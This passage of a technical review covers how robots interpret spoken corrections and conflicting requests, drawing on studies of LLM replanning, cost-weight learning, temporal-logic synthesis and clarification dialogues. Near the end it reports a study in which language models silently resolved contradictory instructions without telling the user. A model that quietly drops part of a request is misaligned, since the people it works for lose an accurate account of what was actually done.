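Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2025), in *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning*, let people change a robot's plan by talking to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When a user asked the robot to pour less water, the model reduced the final tilt of the jug from 90 to 60 degrees, a figure it chose itself. The researchers then tried 20 requests for more or less water, which GPT-4o had also written. The experimenter judged 17 of the resulting plans satisfactory, though the model chose different angles and times for similar requests. One failure was "Could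 you leave a little less space in the glass?" The speaker wants more water, but the model tilted the jug less, perhaps because of the word "less". Changing the amount in the wrong direction is worse than changing it by too much or too little.

### From a comment to a decision tree

Shankar and colleagues' system turns users' comments into if-then rules for three settings: how fast the robot moves, how often it notifies the user, and how much distance it keeps. It could therefore produce a version of any of the four rules above.

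The system first tries to work out what the person needs. For each phase of the task, a language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) reads the comment together with information about the user. It sorts the comment under headings from the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, which therapists use to describe a client's abilities, surroundings and habits. For example, it files "I don't like it on my left side, it makes me feel unsafe" under the client's values and beliefs. It then writes a belief about the preference, with a default, any exceptions and a reason. One belief is that the robot should keep a medium distance by default, but a large one when approaching the user's side, because the user has had a stroke and feels uncomfortable when the robot enters their personal space.

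The written reason gives people a chance to notice that the system has mistaken the cause of a complaint, but it doesn't prevent the mistake. After a stroke, someone who dislikes having a robot on their left may want it to keep farther away, announce itself or come from the right. The three settings control only speed, notifications and distance, so the system would have to turn a request about the side of approach into a change to one of those.

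Next, the model converts the beliefs into one decision tree for each setting. The system runs the whole process ten times, and a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scores the ten candidates. It checks that every question in a tree tests a single condition and has separate yes and no branches, and that every path ends in a valid setting. The system selects the candidate with the highest total score, or the earliest one if there is a tie. If no candidate gets a perfect score, the system stops and requests human review.

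These checks catch malformed trees, but they can miss a well-formed tree that misstates what the speaker meant. Each of the four rules for the frightened speaker could produce a tree that passes every check. If the ten runs produced all four, their scores would tie, and the robot would get whichever rule came first.

### The burden on the user

The ten participants in Shankar and colleagues' study had paralysis in both arms and legs, because of conditions such as spinal cord injury. Their videos showed a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with an arm, fetching objects for a meal in an accessible kitchen. A human operator controlled the arm during filming. Each participant then expressed preferences in three ways, in varying order:

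| Method | What the participant did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Free comments | Spoke or typed about each phase of the task | 6 min 16 s |
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Paired comparisons | Picked the better of two combinations of settings, 153 times | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 comparisons |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Participants also rated free comments as less demanding than comparisons on every scale of a standard workload survey. This is good evidence that speaking is easier than comparing every pair, but few designers would ask a tired user to compare them all, since a program can choose a smaller number of informative pairs.

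The questionnaire is a stronger alternative to free comments. It took two minutes less, and because each answer names a setting and a level, the software doesn't have to infer a cause. Participants found free comments less demanding mentally and physically, but their average ratings for effort and frustration were slightly higher than for the questionnaire. The researchers attribute this to one person who had just finished the comparisons and was exhausted. With only ten participants, excluding that person was enough to bring both averages below the questionnaire's. The researchers' main argument against questionnaires is that someone has to write a new one whenever the robot gains an ability.

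### What the high scores measure

The researchers also checked whether the rules were right, at several points between comment and robot:

| Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three occupational therapists | The model's written reasoning | 93.3% of ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Two experts | Whether each belief reached the decision trees intact | 42 of 42 |
| The researchers | The second model's scores for 360 trees with planted structural faults | 96.9% accurate |
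| The ten participants | Whether the settings derived from their comments were appropriate | 86.7% agreement |
| The same therapists | Whether the final rules were safe and matched the user's preferences | 90.0% agreement |

The perfect score covers only the step from belief to rule. The 42 beliefs were the model's own, so the experts did not test whether the model had understood the user. If the model wrongly concluded that a frightened speaker wanted more distance, and the tree kept the robot farther away, that counted as a success. Even for the step they tested, 42 successes out of 42 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7 percent. The 96.9 percent figure measures only structure.

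The therapists looked at the step from comment to belief, but only one of their three questions about the reasoning was about whether it followed from what the user had said. The other two were about the order of the analysis and the use of professional terms. A therapist also can judge only whether a rule is a plausible response to the comment, and all four rules for "that scared me" are plausible.

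The participants' figure of 86.7 percent is the most relevant because only they knew what they had meant. If each of the ten rated the three settings once, that is 26 of 30 ratings. But they judged the rules before any robot had followed them, and people sometimes approve rules that don't match what they meant.

It is also unclear how much the therapy framework contributes. Shankar and colleagues justify it by citing errors a model made in a pilot when it translated comments directly, but they don't report how many errors there were. They didn't run the finished system without the framework, so a simpler prompt might have worked as well.

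The therapists noticed that a rule can be too general because it ignores how people often get used to a robot. The system does not reduce its notifications over time unless the user asks. The researchers designed it this way because a model's predictions of how preferences will change are likely to be made up. A rule based on a remark about a first encounter therefore stays in force until the user gives feedback again.

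### When users can see the plan

In the study by Merlo and colleagues, users could read each new version of the plan and ask for changes before the robot moved. Ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, started with a plan for wiping the top part of a tray and had to extend it to the whole surface. They made 24 requests and rated the model's response to each. They were satisfied with 17, partly satisfied with 4 and dissatisfied with 3. Everyone ended up with a working plan, after an average of 2.4 requests.

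In some of the partly satisfying responses, the model made only some of the requested changes or added changes that nobody had asked for. The three unsatisfactory responses contained illogical or incoherent changes. Users then went back to the previous version and tried again. One participant began a request with "First of all, you're wrong. The sponge should touch the tray."

In another case, the experimenter rated a plan as satisfactory, but the participant was only partly satisfied. The plan matched the request but left out two positions that the sponge had to reach, which the participant had not mentioned. Like the experimenter, the therapists in Shankar and colleagues' study could compare a rule with the user's comment but not with anything the user had left unsaid.

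The satisfaction rates of the two studies, 17 of 24 responses and 86.7 percent, are not directly comparable. Merlo and colleagues' participants gave instructions for a task with a clear goal, so they could check whether the plan would get the sponge to every corner. The frightened speaker has no such goal, so "Speed = low when approaching" may look like a sensible answer to the complaint even if the problem was that the robot approached silently.

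## How does a correction change what the robot's planner prefers?

The if-then rules that Shankar and colleagues derive from complaints take effect whenever their conditions are true. A correction has a less direct effect in a planner that assigns costs to possible paths. It changes those costs, and the robot moves differently only if a different path then has the lowest cost.

### A weight can change without changing the path

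Suppose a robot carries coffee across a room, past a laptop on a low table, and the user says "stay further from the laptop". The planner describes each path by its features, which are measurable properties such as its length or how close it comes to the laptop. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With two features, the cost might be

cost = length + w × closeness penalty

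where the length is in metres and w is the weight on closeness. In this invented example, the robot has only two paths to choose from. Path 1 is 2.0 m long and has a penalty of 0.8, because it passes right beside the laptop. Path 2 is 2.6 m long and has a penalty of 0.1. Path 2 is cheaper if 2.6 + 0.1w is less than 2.0 + 0.8w, so w has to exceed 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

| w | Cost of path 1 | Cost of path 2 | The robot takes |
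|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 2.65 | Path 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.64 | 2.68 | Path 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.88 | 2.71 | Path 2 |
| 5.0 | 6.00 | 3.10 | Path 2 |

If the correction raises w from 0.5 to 0.8, the robot still takes path 1. The user sees the same movement and will probably conclude that the robot ignored them. If they repeat the request and w rises by another 0.3, the robot switches to the longer path. After that, asking it to go "even further" has no effect however high w goes, because there is no third path.

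Real planners usually have many more paths to choose from, but the problem remains. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car that could steer and accelerate freely. The sets covered the full range of possible differences from the user's true weights, yet the costs of the resulting paths fell into a few clusters. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) calls a set of weights that all produce the same best path an equivalence region, and notes that the user cannot tell such weights apart. A robot could keep raising the weight until the path changes, but in the example this would produce a 60 cm detour, which the user may not have wanted.

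For this reason, Wilde and colleagues judge a robot by its path instead of its weights. They use the user's true weights to calculate the cost of the robot's path and of the best path, then compare the two. If the user's true w is 0.9 and the robot has learned 0.8, the robot takes the wrong path, but its cost is only about 1 percent higher than the best path's. If the true w is 5, the same path has almost twice the cost of the best one.

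### Adding a term to the cost

If the planner has no feature for the laptop, there is no weight to raise, so the correction has to add a term. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* is an early example of this approach. Its neural network takes an overhead image of the scene, the position of the robot arm and the user's sentence, and produces a cost map that assigns a cost to every position. For "stay away from the bottle", the cost is highest at the bottle and falls with distance. A second map covers speed.

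The network also predicts a mask, which marks where the cost map applies. If the mask covers the whole map, as with "stay away from the bottle", the system treats the sentence as a standing constraint and adds its cost from then on. If the mask covers only a strip, as with "go to the left of the bottle", the system treats the sentence as an intermediate goal. It switches off the original goal, guides the arm along the strip, and switches the original goal back on when the arm gets there. The mask therefore determines whether a correction lasts, even if the speaker meant something else.

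In simulation, the planner alone got stuck in 6.4 percent of cases. One sentence of correction freed it in 81 percent of these, and a second sentence raised that to 93 percent. This shows that language can help a stuck planner, but success meant reaching a known target position, so it doesn't show that the robot kept as far from an object as someone wanted. When the system had only the sentence to go on, it succeeded with every change of speed and 95 percent of "stay away" instructions, but only 20 percent of instructions to go behind something. With two identical objects in the scene, it drew a path to each. The training maps for avoiding an object all had the same form, so the network had no examples showing that "much further" means more than "further".

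A newer system, FLEX, changes the list of features and leaves the weights to be learned from demonstrations. In the main example of *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to distance from any electronic device, and removes distance from a bowl as irrelevant. FLEX scored at least 0.91 in all seven simulated navigation scenarios, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. A system that could only add features scored as low as 0.59.

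Broadening "laptop" to "electronics" is a guess about how general the preference is. In a study with 12 participants, the researchers assigned the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the broad version was correct by design. Someone who worries only about the laptop would get needless detours around a phone. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX handles widely shared preferences much better than personal ones. It also can't fully use "Stay even further away from the laptop", an example the researchers give, because the laptop is already on the list and FLEX doesn't infer weights from language. In the example above, w would stay at 0.5 until a new demonstration changed it.

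### Combining words with a physical correction

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, do use language to change the weights, together with a physical correction that the user makes at the same time. For example, someone steers a semi-autonomous car away from a traffic cone while saying "Stay away from the cones!" The steering alone is ambiguous, because it may also take the car off the centre of its lane or closer to a puddle. The system combines the two in four steps:

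1. It calculates how much the physical correction changed each feature.
2. A language model reads the sentence and these changes, and marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant.
3. A second call to a language model proposes a shift in each weight and gives a confidence from 0 to 1.
4. A formula combines the physical correction, the proposed shift and the old weight.

The formula comes from Bayesian updating, which starts from a prior belief and moves it towards new evidence, by more if the evidence is more reliable. For each weight, it is

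new weight = old weight + (s·Δ + μ) / (λ·s + 1)

Here Δ is the change that the physical correction suggests, μ is the shift that the words suggest, and s is the uncertainty about the words, which shrinks as the model's confidence grows. A larger λ keeps the weight closer to its old value. λ is about 1 for a relevant feature and very large for an irrelevant one, so the weights of irrelevant features normally barely change.

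In the laptop example, suppose w starts at 0.5, a nudge on its own would add 0.2, and the words suggest adding 0.6. With the settings that Abi Nader and colleagues use to illustrate the formula, s is roughly ((1 − confidence) / confidence)², which gives:

| Confidence in the words | s | Change in w | New w | The robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | +0.22 | 0.72 | Path 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.40 | 0.90 | Path 2 |
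| 0.9 | 0.01 | +0.60 | 1.10 | Path 2 |

The same sentence and nudge can therefore change the robot's path or leave it unchanged, depending on the confidence figure the language model supplies. Abi Nader and colleagues assume these figures are reasonably well calibrated, and say they have not yet tested how errors in them would affect the results.

They first tested QuickLAP with a simulated driver who made four corrections in each of four road scenes. Their measure was the error in the learned weights, averaged over six ways of wording the request:

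| Scene | Error, physical correction only | Error, QuickLAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, one cone | 0.69 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and another car | 0.45 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.32 | 0.21 | 35% |

The paper's summary reports a reduction of over 70 percent, but the reductions in the two busier scenes were much smaller. These figures also measure error in the weights, so by Wilde and colleagues' argument they don't show how much better the car drove. A 23 percent reduction could leave the car's path unchanged or move it clear of the cone.

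Clearer wording reduced the error. Averaged over the scenes, it was 0.51 for physical corrections alone, 0.28 with "Be careful", and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone". "Be careful" doesn't mention a cone, but the language model's input also includes which features the steering changed. When the researchers withheld that information, the error was much higher. However, including it means the words and the steering are no longer independent evidence. If the user's hand slips, that can also distort how the model interprets the sentence, and the formula doesn't correct for this overlap.

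In the simulations, a language version that used the physical correction only as background for the language model did about as well as the full system. But when 15 non-experts used a steering wheel to teach a simulated car a driving style the researchers had shown them, the full system had a significantly lower error than either the language version or physical corrections alone. Participants preferred it to both. They also found it more understandable than physical corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use. Participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't match any of the features, so more of the information came from the steering. One participant said "stay away" while mistakenly moving towards the obstacle, and the words kept the system from learning the opposite of what the person wanted.

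### Editing the path with code

A correction can also change the path directly, without changing the weights. In *OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a short program that moves the points of a planned path or changes the speed at each one. An optimiser then smooths the result and keeps it within limits on speed, workspace and distance from obstacles. The user sees the old and new paths, the numbers used in the program and a plain-language explanation, and can then ask for further changes. Because the program can move the points itself, a request is less likely to fall below a threshold and be lost, as happened in the laptop example.

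Seeing the program can also help users catch a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the program moves every point a tenth of the way towards a cassette. Suppose the model reused this code for "stay further from the laptop" and only reversed the direction. A point 10 cm from the laptop would move 1 cm away, while a point 2 m from it would move 20 cm, so the path would barely change near the laptop, where the extra distance matters most. A programmer could see this in the code and fix it in one line, but other users would have to notice it in the plot or the explanation.

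Maurya and colleagues point out that "Stay at a larger distance from the cup" is ambiguous, because one user may want to move only the nearby points and another the whole path. Follow-up requests can also be ambiguous, since "a bit further" could refer to the first path or the latest one. The interface therefore makes users choose between "original" and "current".

Thirty participants, half of them robotics experts, evaluated the system's paths 690 times. They rated 81.4 percent as correct, meaning a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and gave the explanations an average of 4.1 for usefulness. No one judged a path they had refined themselves, but like the therapists in Shankar and colleagues' study, the judges couldn't check for wishes left unsaid. This kind of edit also doesn't change the planner's costs, so unless the robot runs the program again, its next trip will take it just as close to the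 laptop.

### When does a second signal help?

A second signal removes an ambiguity if it rules out readings that the first one leaves open. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a mug near a laptop, a table and a person. "Stay away" could refer to any of the three. A demonstrated path that bends away from the laptop and towards the person could mean "avoid the laptop" or "stay close to the person". Only avoiding the laptop fits both the words and the path. The paper's system shows a language model the sentence, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks for an instruction that would explain why the two paths differ. If the demonstration also keeps away from the table, more than one answer fits, and the system trains on all of them. The full method, which also teaches the robot to disregard irrelevant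 measurements, performed up to 15 percent better than earlier methods while using up to 4.7 times less data.

The moment when someone steps in is another possible signal. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm's movements. How people changed the movement was a good guide to their goal, while the robot's behaviour just before the correction was more useful for predicting when they would intervene. Combining the two sources worked well for both predictions, but not significantly better than the best single source for either. The study involved no speech, and the researchers haven't yet used what they learned to control a robot. Still, timing might help to work out which moment "that scared me" refers to.

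Two signals don't help if the robot cannot represent the feature they both concern. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot whose only adjustable feature is its distance from the table. When a person pushes the arm to keep a coffee mug upright, the robot attributes the push to distance, learns a false weight and starts to move back and forth. The paper's method estimates how well the known features explain each push, and learns less from pushes they explain badly. This greatly reduces the false learning but doesn't identify the missing feature, a limitation that *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) acknowledges in an earlier version of the method.

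QuickLAP works with a fixed list of features. If the mug's angle isn't on that list, neither the push nor the words "keep it upright" can change the right weight, even though together they would make the meaning obvious to another person. FLEX could in principle add the angle, provided the robot can measure it.

This limit can matter more than the wording of the correction. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, studied vision-language-action policies, which have no explicit cost to adjust. Their system turns a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a brief push added to the arm's own movement. After the researchers moved the robot's base, such corrections raised its success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 to 30 out of 30. But in over 70 percent of the instructions that the policies failed in simulation, the robot had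 the wrong target or plan, and a push can't express "the other bowl". A correction can also do harm when the robot repeats it. In one simulated task with a microwave, the same push fixed 5 of 9 failed attempts but caused 8 of 41 successful ones to fail.

Words and a nudge also leave out the same information because they come from the same situation. If someone pushes a full cup away from the laptop while saying "stay further from the laptop," the robot gets two signals about the laptop but none about whether to keep its distance when the cup is empty. A second nudge with a full cup would not settle this. The robot would have better evidence if it later passed close to the laptop with an empty cup and the user watched without objecting.

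## What happens when a request conflicts with other requests or with what the robot can do?

People give a household robot requests at different times and rarely check them against each other. Suppose a parent says in the morning, "stay out of the kitchen while the baby sleeps". After lunch, with the baby asleep, the parent says, "bring my cup from the kitchen". In LTL, the two requests are G(baby_asleep → ¬kitchen) and F cup_delivered. In the robot's model of the home, the robot can only pick up the cup by going into the kitchen.

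The robot can treat the new request in at least three ways. In the table, fetching_cup is true from when the robot sets off until it hands over the cup.

| Treatment | Specification | During this nap | If someone wants a spoon during the next nap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both requests | F cup_delivered ∧ G(baby_asleep → ¬kitchen) | Waits outside | Waits outside |
| Make an exception | F cup_delivered ∧ G((baby_asleep ∧ ¬fetching_cup) → ¬kitchen) | Fetches the cup | Waits outside |
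| Replace the older request | F cup_delivered | Fetches the cup | Goes in |

"Eventually" has no deadline, so the robot can satisfy the first specification by waiting for the baby to wake. The specification becomes a contradiction if the parent wants the cup within ten minutes and the nap will last another forty.

The other two treatments change the old formula. Baral and Zhao (2008) point out in *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics that Facilitate Elaboration Tolerant Revision of Goals* that LTL is monotonic, meaning that adding a formula never cancels anything that followed from the earlier ones. In their language, each rule has a label, later rules can attach exceptions to it, and a program translates the result into ordinary LTL. A weak exception switches the rule off, while a strong exception requires the opposite. The exception in the table is weak, so the robot may enter the kitchen. A strong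 exception would require the robot to be in the kitchen the whole time it was fetching the cup during a nap, so it couldn't carry the cup out until the baby woke.

People may revise a request several times. In an example from Baral and Zhao, someone asks an office assistant for coffee, then remembers that the machine may be broken and says tea will do if it is. They then hear that a new machine may have arrived and want coffee after all if it has. Baral and Zhao's language can express all of these changes, but a robot can't use it to work out which change a speaker meant. The parent may have forgotten about the nap, decided that the cup mattered more, or assumed that the robot would wait, and the two formulas are the same in all three cases.

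### Listing the ways out

When requests conflict, a program can at least list the options. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that computes minimal conflicts and minimal corrections. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but dropping any one of them makes the rest possible. A minimal correction is a smallest set of goals to give up so that a plan exists for all the others, and it must include at least one goal from every conflict. In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time. The planner can report that one of the two must be dropped, but it has no information about which one the parent would rather keep.

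The list of conflicts can be long. The researchers asked 131 people to plan an afternoon with 19 goals, which had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. The participants knew how many points each goal was worth, but the planner did not. About half the participants typed their own questions to the planner or picked suggested ones, and the rest used fixed templates. The two groups averaged 20.8 and 20.5 points out of a possible 27, and only about one person in seven in either group found the best plan within 15 minutes. Unlike a parent with a sleeping baby, these participants knew exactly how much each goal mattered.

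### Impossible, or only impossible to guarantee

A specification is unsatisfiable if the robot cannot meet it under any circumstances. It is unrealisable if the robot could meet it in some circumstances but has no strategy that works in all the circumstances the specification allows. Raman and Kress-Gazit, in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, use the example of a robot that has to patrol several rooms. The task is unsatisfiable if no route connects the rooms, and unrealisable if a route exists but someone could block it by shutting a door.

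Keeping both kitchen requests makes the specification unrealisable. The robot can deliver the cup if the baby wakes, but the specification doesn't guarantee that the baby will ever wake.

Synthesis finds such problems by treating the task as a game. At each step the environment moves first, for example by waking the baby or closing a door, and the robot responds. The program looks for a strategy that meets the robot's requirements whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions. Such a strategy becomes the controller. If none exists, the program can work out a counterstrategy, a way for the environment to make the robot fail. Here the counterstrategy is for the baby to stay asleep. The robot always has a permitted move, since it can keep standing in the hall, but it never reaches its goal.

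Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) note in *Unsynthesizable Cores* that synthesis with the algorithms used in this work fails if and only if no controller achieves the specified behaviour. A failure therefore proves that the request is impossible as specified, but only in the robot's model. If the map is missing a door, synthesis can fail for an errand that is easy in the real building.

### Reporting the fault in words

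A robot that reports only that it failed is not much help to someone who has given it twenty rules. In *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013) built one of the first systems to explain such failures to untrained users in ordinary language, and Lignos and colleagues later extended it.

Their system first narrows down which requests cause the failure. Given "Don't go to the kitchen", "Visit the kitchen" and "Always activate your camera", one method removes one rule at a time and tries synthesis again. Synthesis still fails without the camera rule, so the program leaves that rule out of the explanation. Removing "Don't go to the kitchen" lets synthesis succeed, which shows that this rule is part of the conflict. When a specification is unsatisfiable, the program can often use a faster method, which writes out the first several time steps as a problem in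 ordinary logic and uses a standard solver to find a minimal set of conflicting parts.

The system then uses a record it made during translation to trace those pieces back to the user's sentences. For the kitchen requests, it reports that it cannot achieve the goal of visiting the kitchen and quotes the two sentences responsible.

This is more useful when no two requests clash on their own. In a hospital example, the robot must always have its camera on, must not use it in restricted areas, must avoid the lounge, and starts in a central hall, which is restricted. The explanation includes all four requests. The lounge request matters because the lounge is the only unrestricted place the robot could have moved into at once with its camera on.

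Unrealisable tasks are harder to explain because the problem depends on what someone else does. For "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", the system lets the user play the robot in a game against the environment. The environment moves the person being followed into the kitchen. When the user tries to follow, the system blocks the move and shows the rule it would break. The user can then drop the rule or add the assumption that the person will never go into the kitchen.

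There is little evidence on how well people understand these explanations. The 14 users mentioned earlier tested how well the system interpreted commands, not how well people understood its fault reports. The analysis also covers only logical faults, not problems such as a turn too tight for the robot.

### Asking about a missing assumption

Instead of leaving the repair to the user, the robot can propose one. Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, had a two-armed Baxter robot sort coloured cubes into bins and stack them. When an instruction turned out to be unrealisable, the robot went through these steps:

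1. It added what it could currently see, such as a blue cube on the table and an open bin, and tried synthesis again.
2. If that failed, it used the counterstrategy to find an assumption that would rule out the failure.
3. It turned the assumption into a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the blue block remain within reach?"
4. If the user said yes, it added the assumption and tried again. It stopped when synthesis succeeded or the user had rejected every proposal.

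The robot also asks for help in some of its questions. When a blue cube was on top of the red one, the robot asked whether the red cube would stay within reach and whether the user would remove the blue cube.

The reported results are about the step before these questions. The researchers collected 60 written instructions from online workers and trained a language model on them. When tested on the same 60, the model recovered the full meaning of 42, which is a weak result because it had been trained on all of them. The researchers showed the dialogue working on the robot but didn't study how people answered.

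A yes to this kind of question is a prediction or a promise. In the kitchen example, the robot might ask, "Will the baby wake up and stay awake long enough for me to get the cup?" Any parent would say yes. Synthesis would then succeed, and the robot would wait outside the kitchen, perhaps for two hours, with a controller that provably delivers the cup eventually. The parent's answer repairs the specification, but the robot still hasn't asked whether the parent wanted the cup now.

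Questions about facts are easier to answer. In *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots*, Rosser, Arkin and colleagues (2023) simulated Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. The robot's model of the station included three modules, Kibo, Harmony and Columbus, but not the connections between them. Harmony lies between the other two. When the robot couldn't carry out a command, it tested one possible connection at a time by trying to synthesize a controller with that connection added. It asked about a connection only if adding it would make the task possible.

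| What the human said first | Command | Robot's questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both connections | Go to Kibo | None | |
| Kibo connects to Harmony | Go to Columbus | Does Kibo connect to Columbus? Does Harmony connect to Columbus? | No, yes |
| Harmony connects to Columbus | Go to Columbus | Does Harmony connect to Kibo? | Yes |

The robot needed about five to seven seconds to produce its first question and about three more for another. It completed the trip in all three scenarios, but the demonstration used a tiny map and a language model trained on 15 sentences. The method can also add only one missing fact at a time. If the human had given neither connection, the robot could only have asked about a direct passage from Kibo to Columbus, and after a "no" it would have had no other question to ask. A mistaken "yes" would be worse, because the robot's controller would be provably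 correct only for a station with a passage that doesn't exist.

A program can also repair a specification without asking anyone. *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (2022) describes automatic repairs that always remove the fewest behaviours from the original specification. This is a sensible default for engineers, but the number of behaviours removed doesn't reliably predict which repairs a parent would mind.

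### Penalties and priorities

If nobody is available to answer, the robot needs some rule for deciding which request gives way. Suppose the nap will last another 40 minutes and there is a spare cup in the dining room. The robot then has three plans:

| Plan | Minutes in the kitchen during the nap | The right cup? | Minutes until delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch now | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| Wait | 0 | Yes | 40 |
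| Bring the spare | 0 | No | 3 |

If the nap rule and the right cup are both hard constraints, the robot waits. If the parent also sets a hard limit of ten minutes, no plan satisfies all three constraints.

If the nap rule and the right cup are soft constraints instead, the robot can score each plan and choose the one with the lowest score. The score is the number of minutes until delivery, plus a penalty of w for each minute in the kitchen during the nap and 25 for the wrong cup. Waiting scores 40, bringing the spare cup scores 28, and fetching the right cup now scores 2 + w. The robot therefore fetches the right cup now if w = 20, for a score of 22, but brings the spare if w = 30, because fetching now would score 32.

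Strict priority uses an order instead of weights. The robot compares plans on the most important requirement first, and looks at the next one only to break ties:

| Order of importance | Plan chosen |
|---|---|
| Nap, right cup, speed | Wait |
| Nap, speed, right cup | Bring the spare |
| Right cup, speed, nap | Fetch now |

The two methods differ most in extreme cases. If the nap ranks first and the right cup second, the robot will wait eight hours for the baby to wake. With penalties, a long enough delay outweighs any rule. Even at w = 100, a robot with no spare cup will enter the kitchen if it expects the nap to last more than 102 minutes. Letting a delay override a rule may be reasonable for a nap, but not for hot oil near a child, so engineers usually make safety rules hard constraints.

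Formal languages can record such choices. For example, *A Non-Monotonic Goal Specification Language for Planning with Preferences* (Son, Pontelli and Baral, 2012) presents one that allows inconsistent goals and priorities among them. Somebody still has to supply the order or the weights, and the parent gave neither. An order is probably easier to ask about, since few people could say how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid one minute of noise.

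### Learning preferences within fixed limits

A robot can avoid some of these trade-offs if it only has to choose among plans that are already acceptable. *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a robot that helps people eat. Engineers write fixed constraints, for example that the arm must not hit anything and must be able to reach the plate. Many plans usually meet all of these constraints, and the robot chooses among them using further constraints it learns from the user.

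Some learned constraints are numerical. The robot scores how much its arm blocks the user's view, sometimes asks whether the view is blocked, and adjusts the highest score it allows. Others are verbal. For example, a language model writes a short summary of which dips the user likes with which food, then applies it. While learning, the robot favors plans with the most uncertain outcomes, as long as they satisfy the fixed constraints. In a simulated task of bringing books to someone in bed, it might offer a type of book it has no information about instead of one similar to the last successful choice.

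In three simulated environments, this method learned preferences faster and better than four simpler versions. In an online study, 60 people planned five meals and gave feedback after each. From the second meal on, they significantly preferred the personalised choices to those of a robot that had learned nothing. One participant then had the fifth meal with a real robot. It moved the plate to keep its arm out of the person's view, and later did the same with a drink that was not in the earlier meals. The online participants judged descriptions and pictures, so there is much less evidence about how people feel when the robot feeds them.

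Sometimes no acceptable plan meets the learned preferences. The researchers tested this in a cooking simulation where ingredients often ran short:

| What the robot did | Meals served | Preferences met |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the preferences if no plan met them | 100% | 21% |
| Never dropped them | 31% | 95% |
| Had learned no preferences | 100% | 0% |

The 95 percent presumably refers to the meals that were served. If so, the first two robots produced a meal the user liked about equally often, in 21 and 29 percent of cases. Otherwise, one served something else and the other served nothing. Silver and colleagues suggest that a robot could tell the user about the problem and offer the alternative.

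The fallback in this test drops all the learned preferences together, so a robot that couldn't avoid blocking the television might also stop using the right sauce. Minimal corrections like those Fouilhé and colleagues compute would drop fewer preferences. The method also depends on putting each rule in the right group. If "stay out of the kitchen while the baby sleeps" is a learned preference, the robot may drop it to fetch a cup, but if it is a fixed constraint, later feedback can't soften it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the fixed constraints are correct, and that some preferences, such as wanting the robot to be as fast as safety allows, would fit better as costs.

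### Consistent but wrong

A conflict check only catches requests that cannot all be met, and a mistranslation can hide a conflict. Suppose the translator renders "while" as "until" and turns the nap rule into ¬kitchen U baby_asleep, which means "stay out of the kitchen until the baby is asleep". The baby is already asleep, so the formula is satisfied immediately. Synthesis then finds no conflict, and the robot enters the kitchen during the nap.

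A language model may also resolve a conflict without telling the user, before the requests reach the planner. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models writing tasks with contradictory instructions, such as writing an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was good at telling whether instructions conflicted when asked directly. But when it was just given a task with one or two conflicts, it mentioned them in only 45 percent of cases, and GPT-4o went ahead without comment in 97.5 percent. Those models are now old and the tasks didn't involve robots, but a translator that behaved this way would give the planner a consistent specification with one of the parent's requests missing.

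Assumptions can cause a similar problem. A synthesised controller only has to succeed if its assumptions hold, so if they can't all be true, any behaviour counts as a success. For example, two careless answers from the user might add the assumptions that the baby will wake up this afternoon and that the baby will sleep all afternoon. Raman and Kress-Gazit warn that synthesis can then produce a controller that does nothing, and their software checks for such cases. Synthesis doesn't fail in any of these cases, so a robot that asks questions only after a failure wouldn't ask any.

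Checking the formulas does not show whether the robot can detect a rule's condition in practice. G(baby_asleep → ¬kitchen) correctly translates a request to stay out of the kitchen while the baby is asleep, and in the robot's model the baby sometimes sleeps. But if the robot's baby monitor is unplugged, baby_asleep stays false all day. The robot can then enter the kitchen during any nap, and its log will show no violations.

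## How can a robot tell that it should ask before acting?

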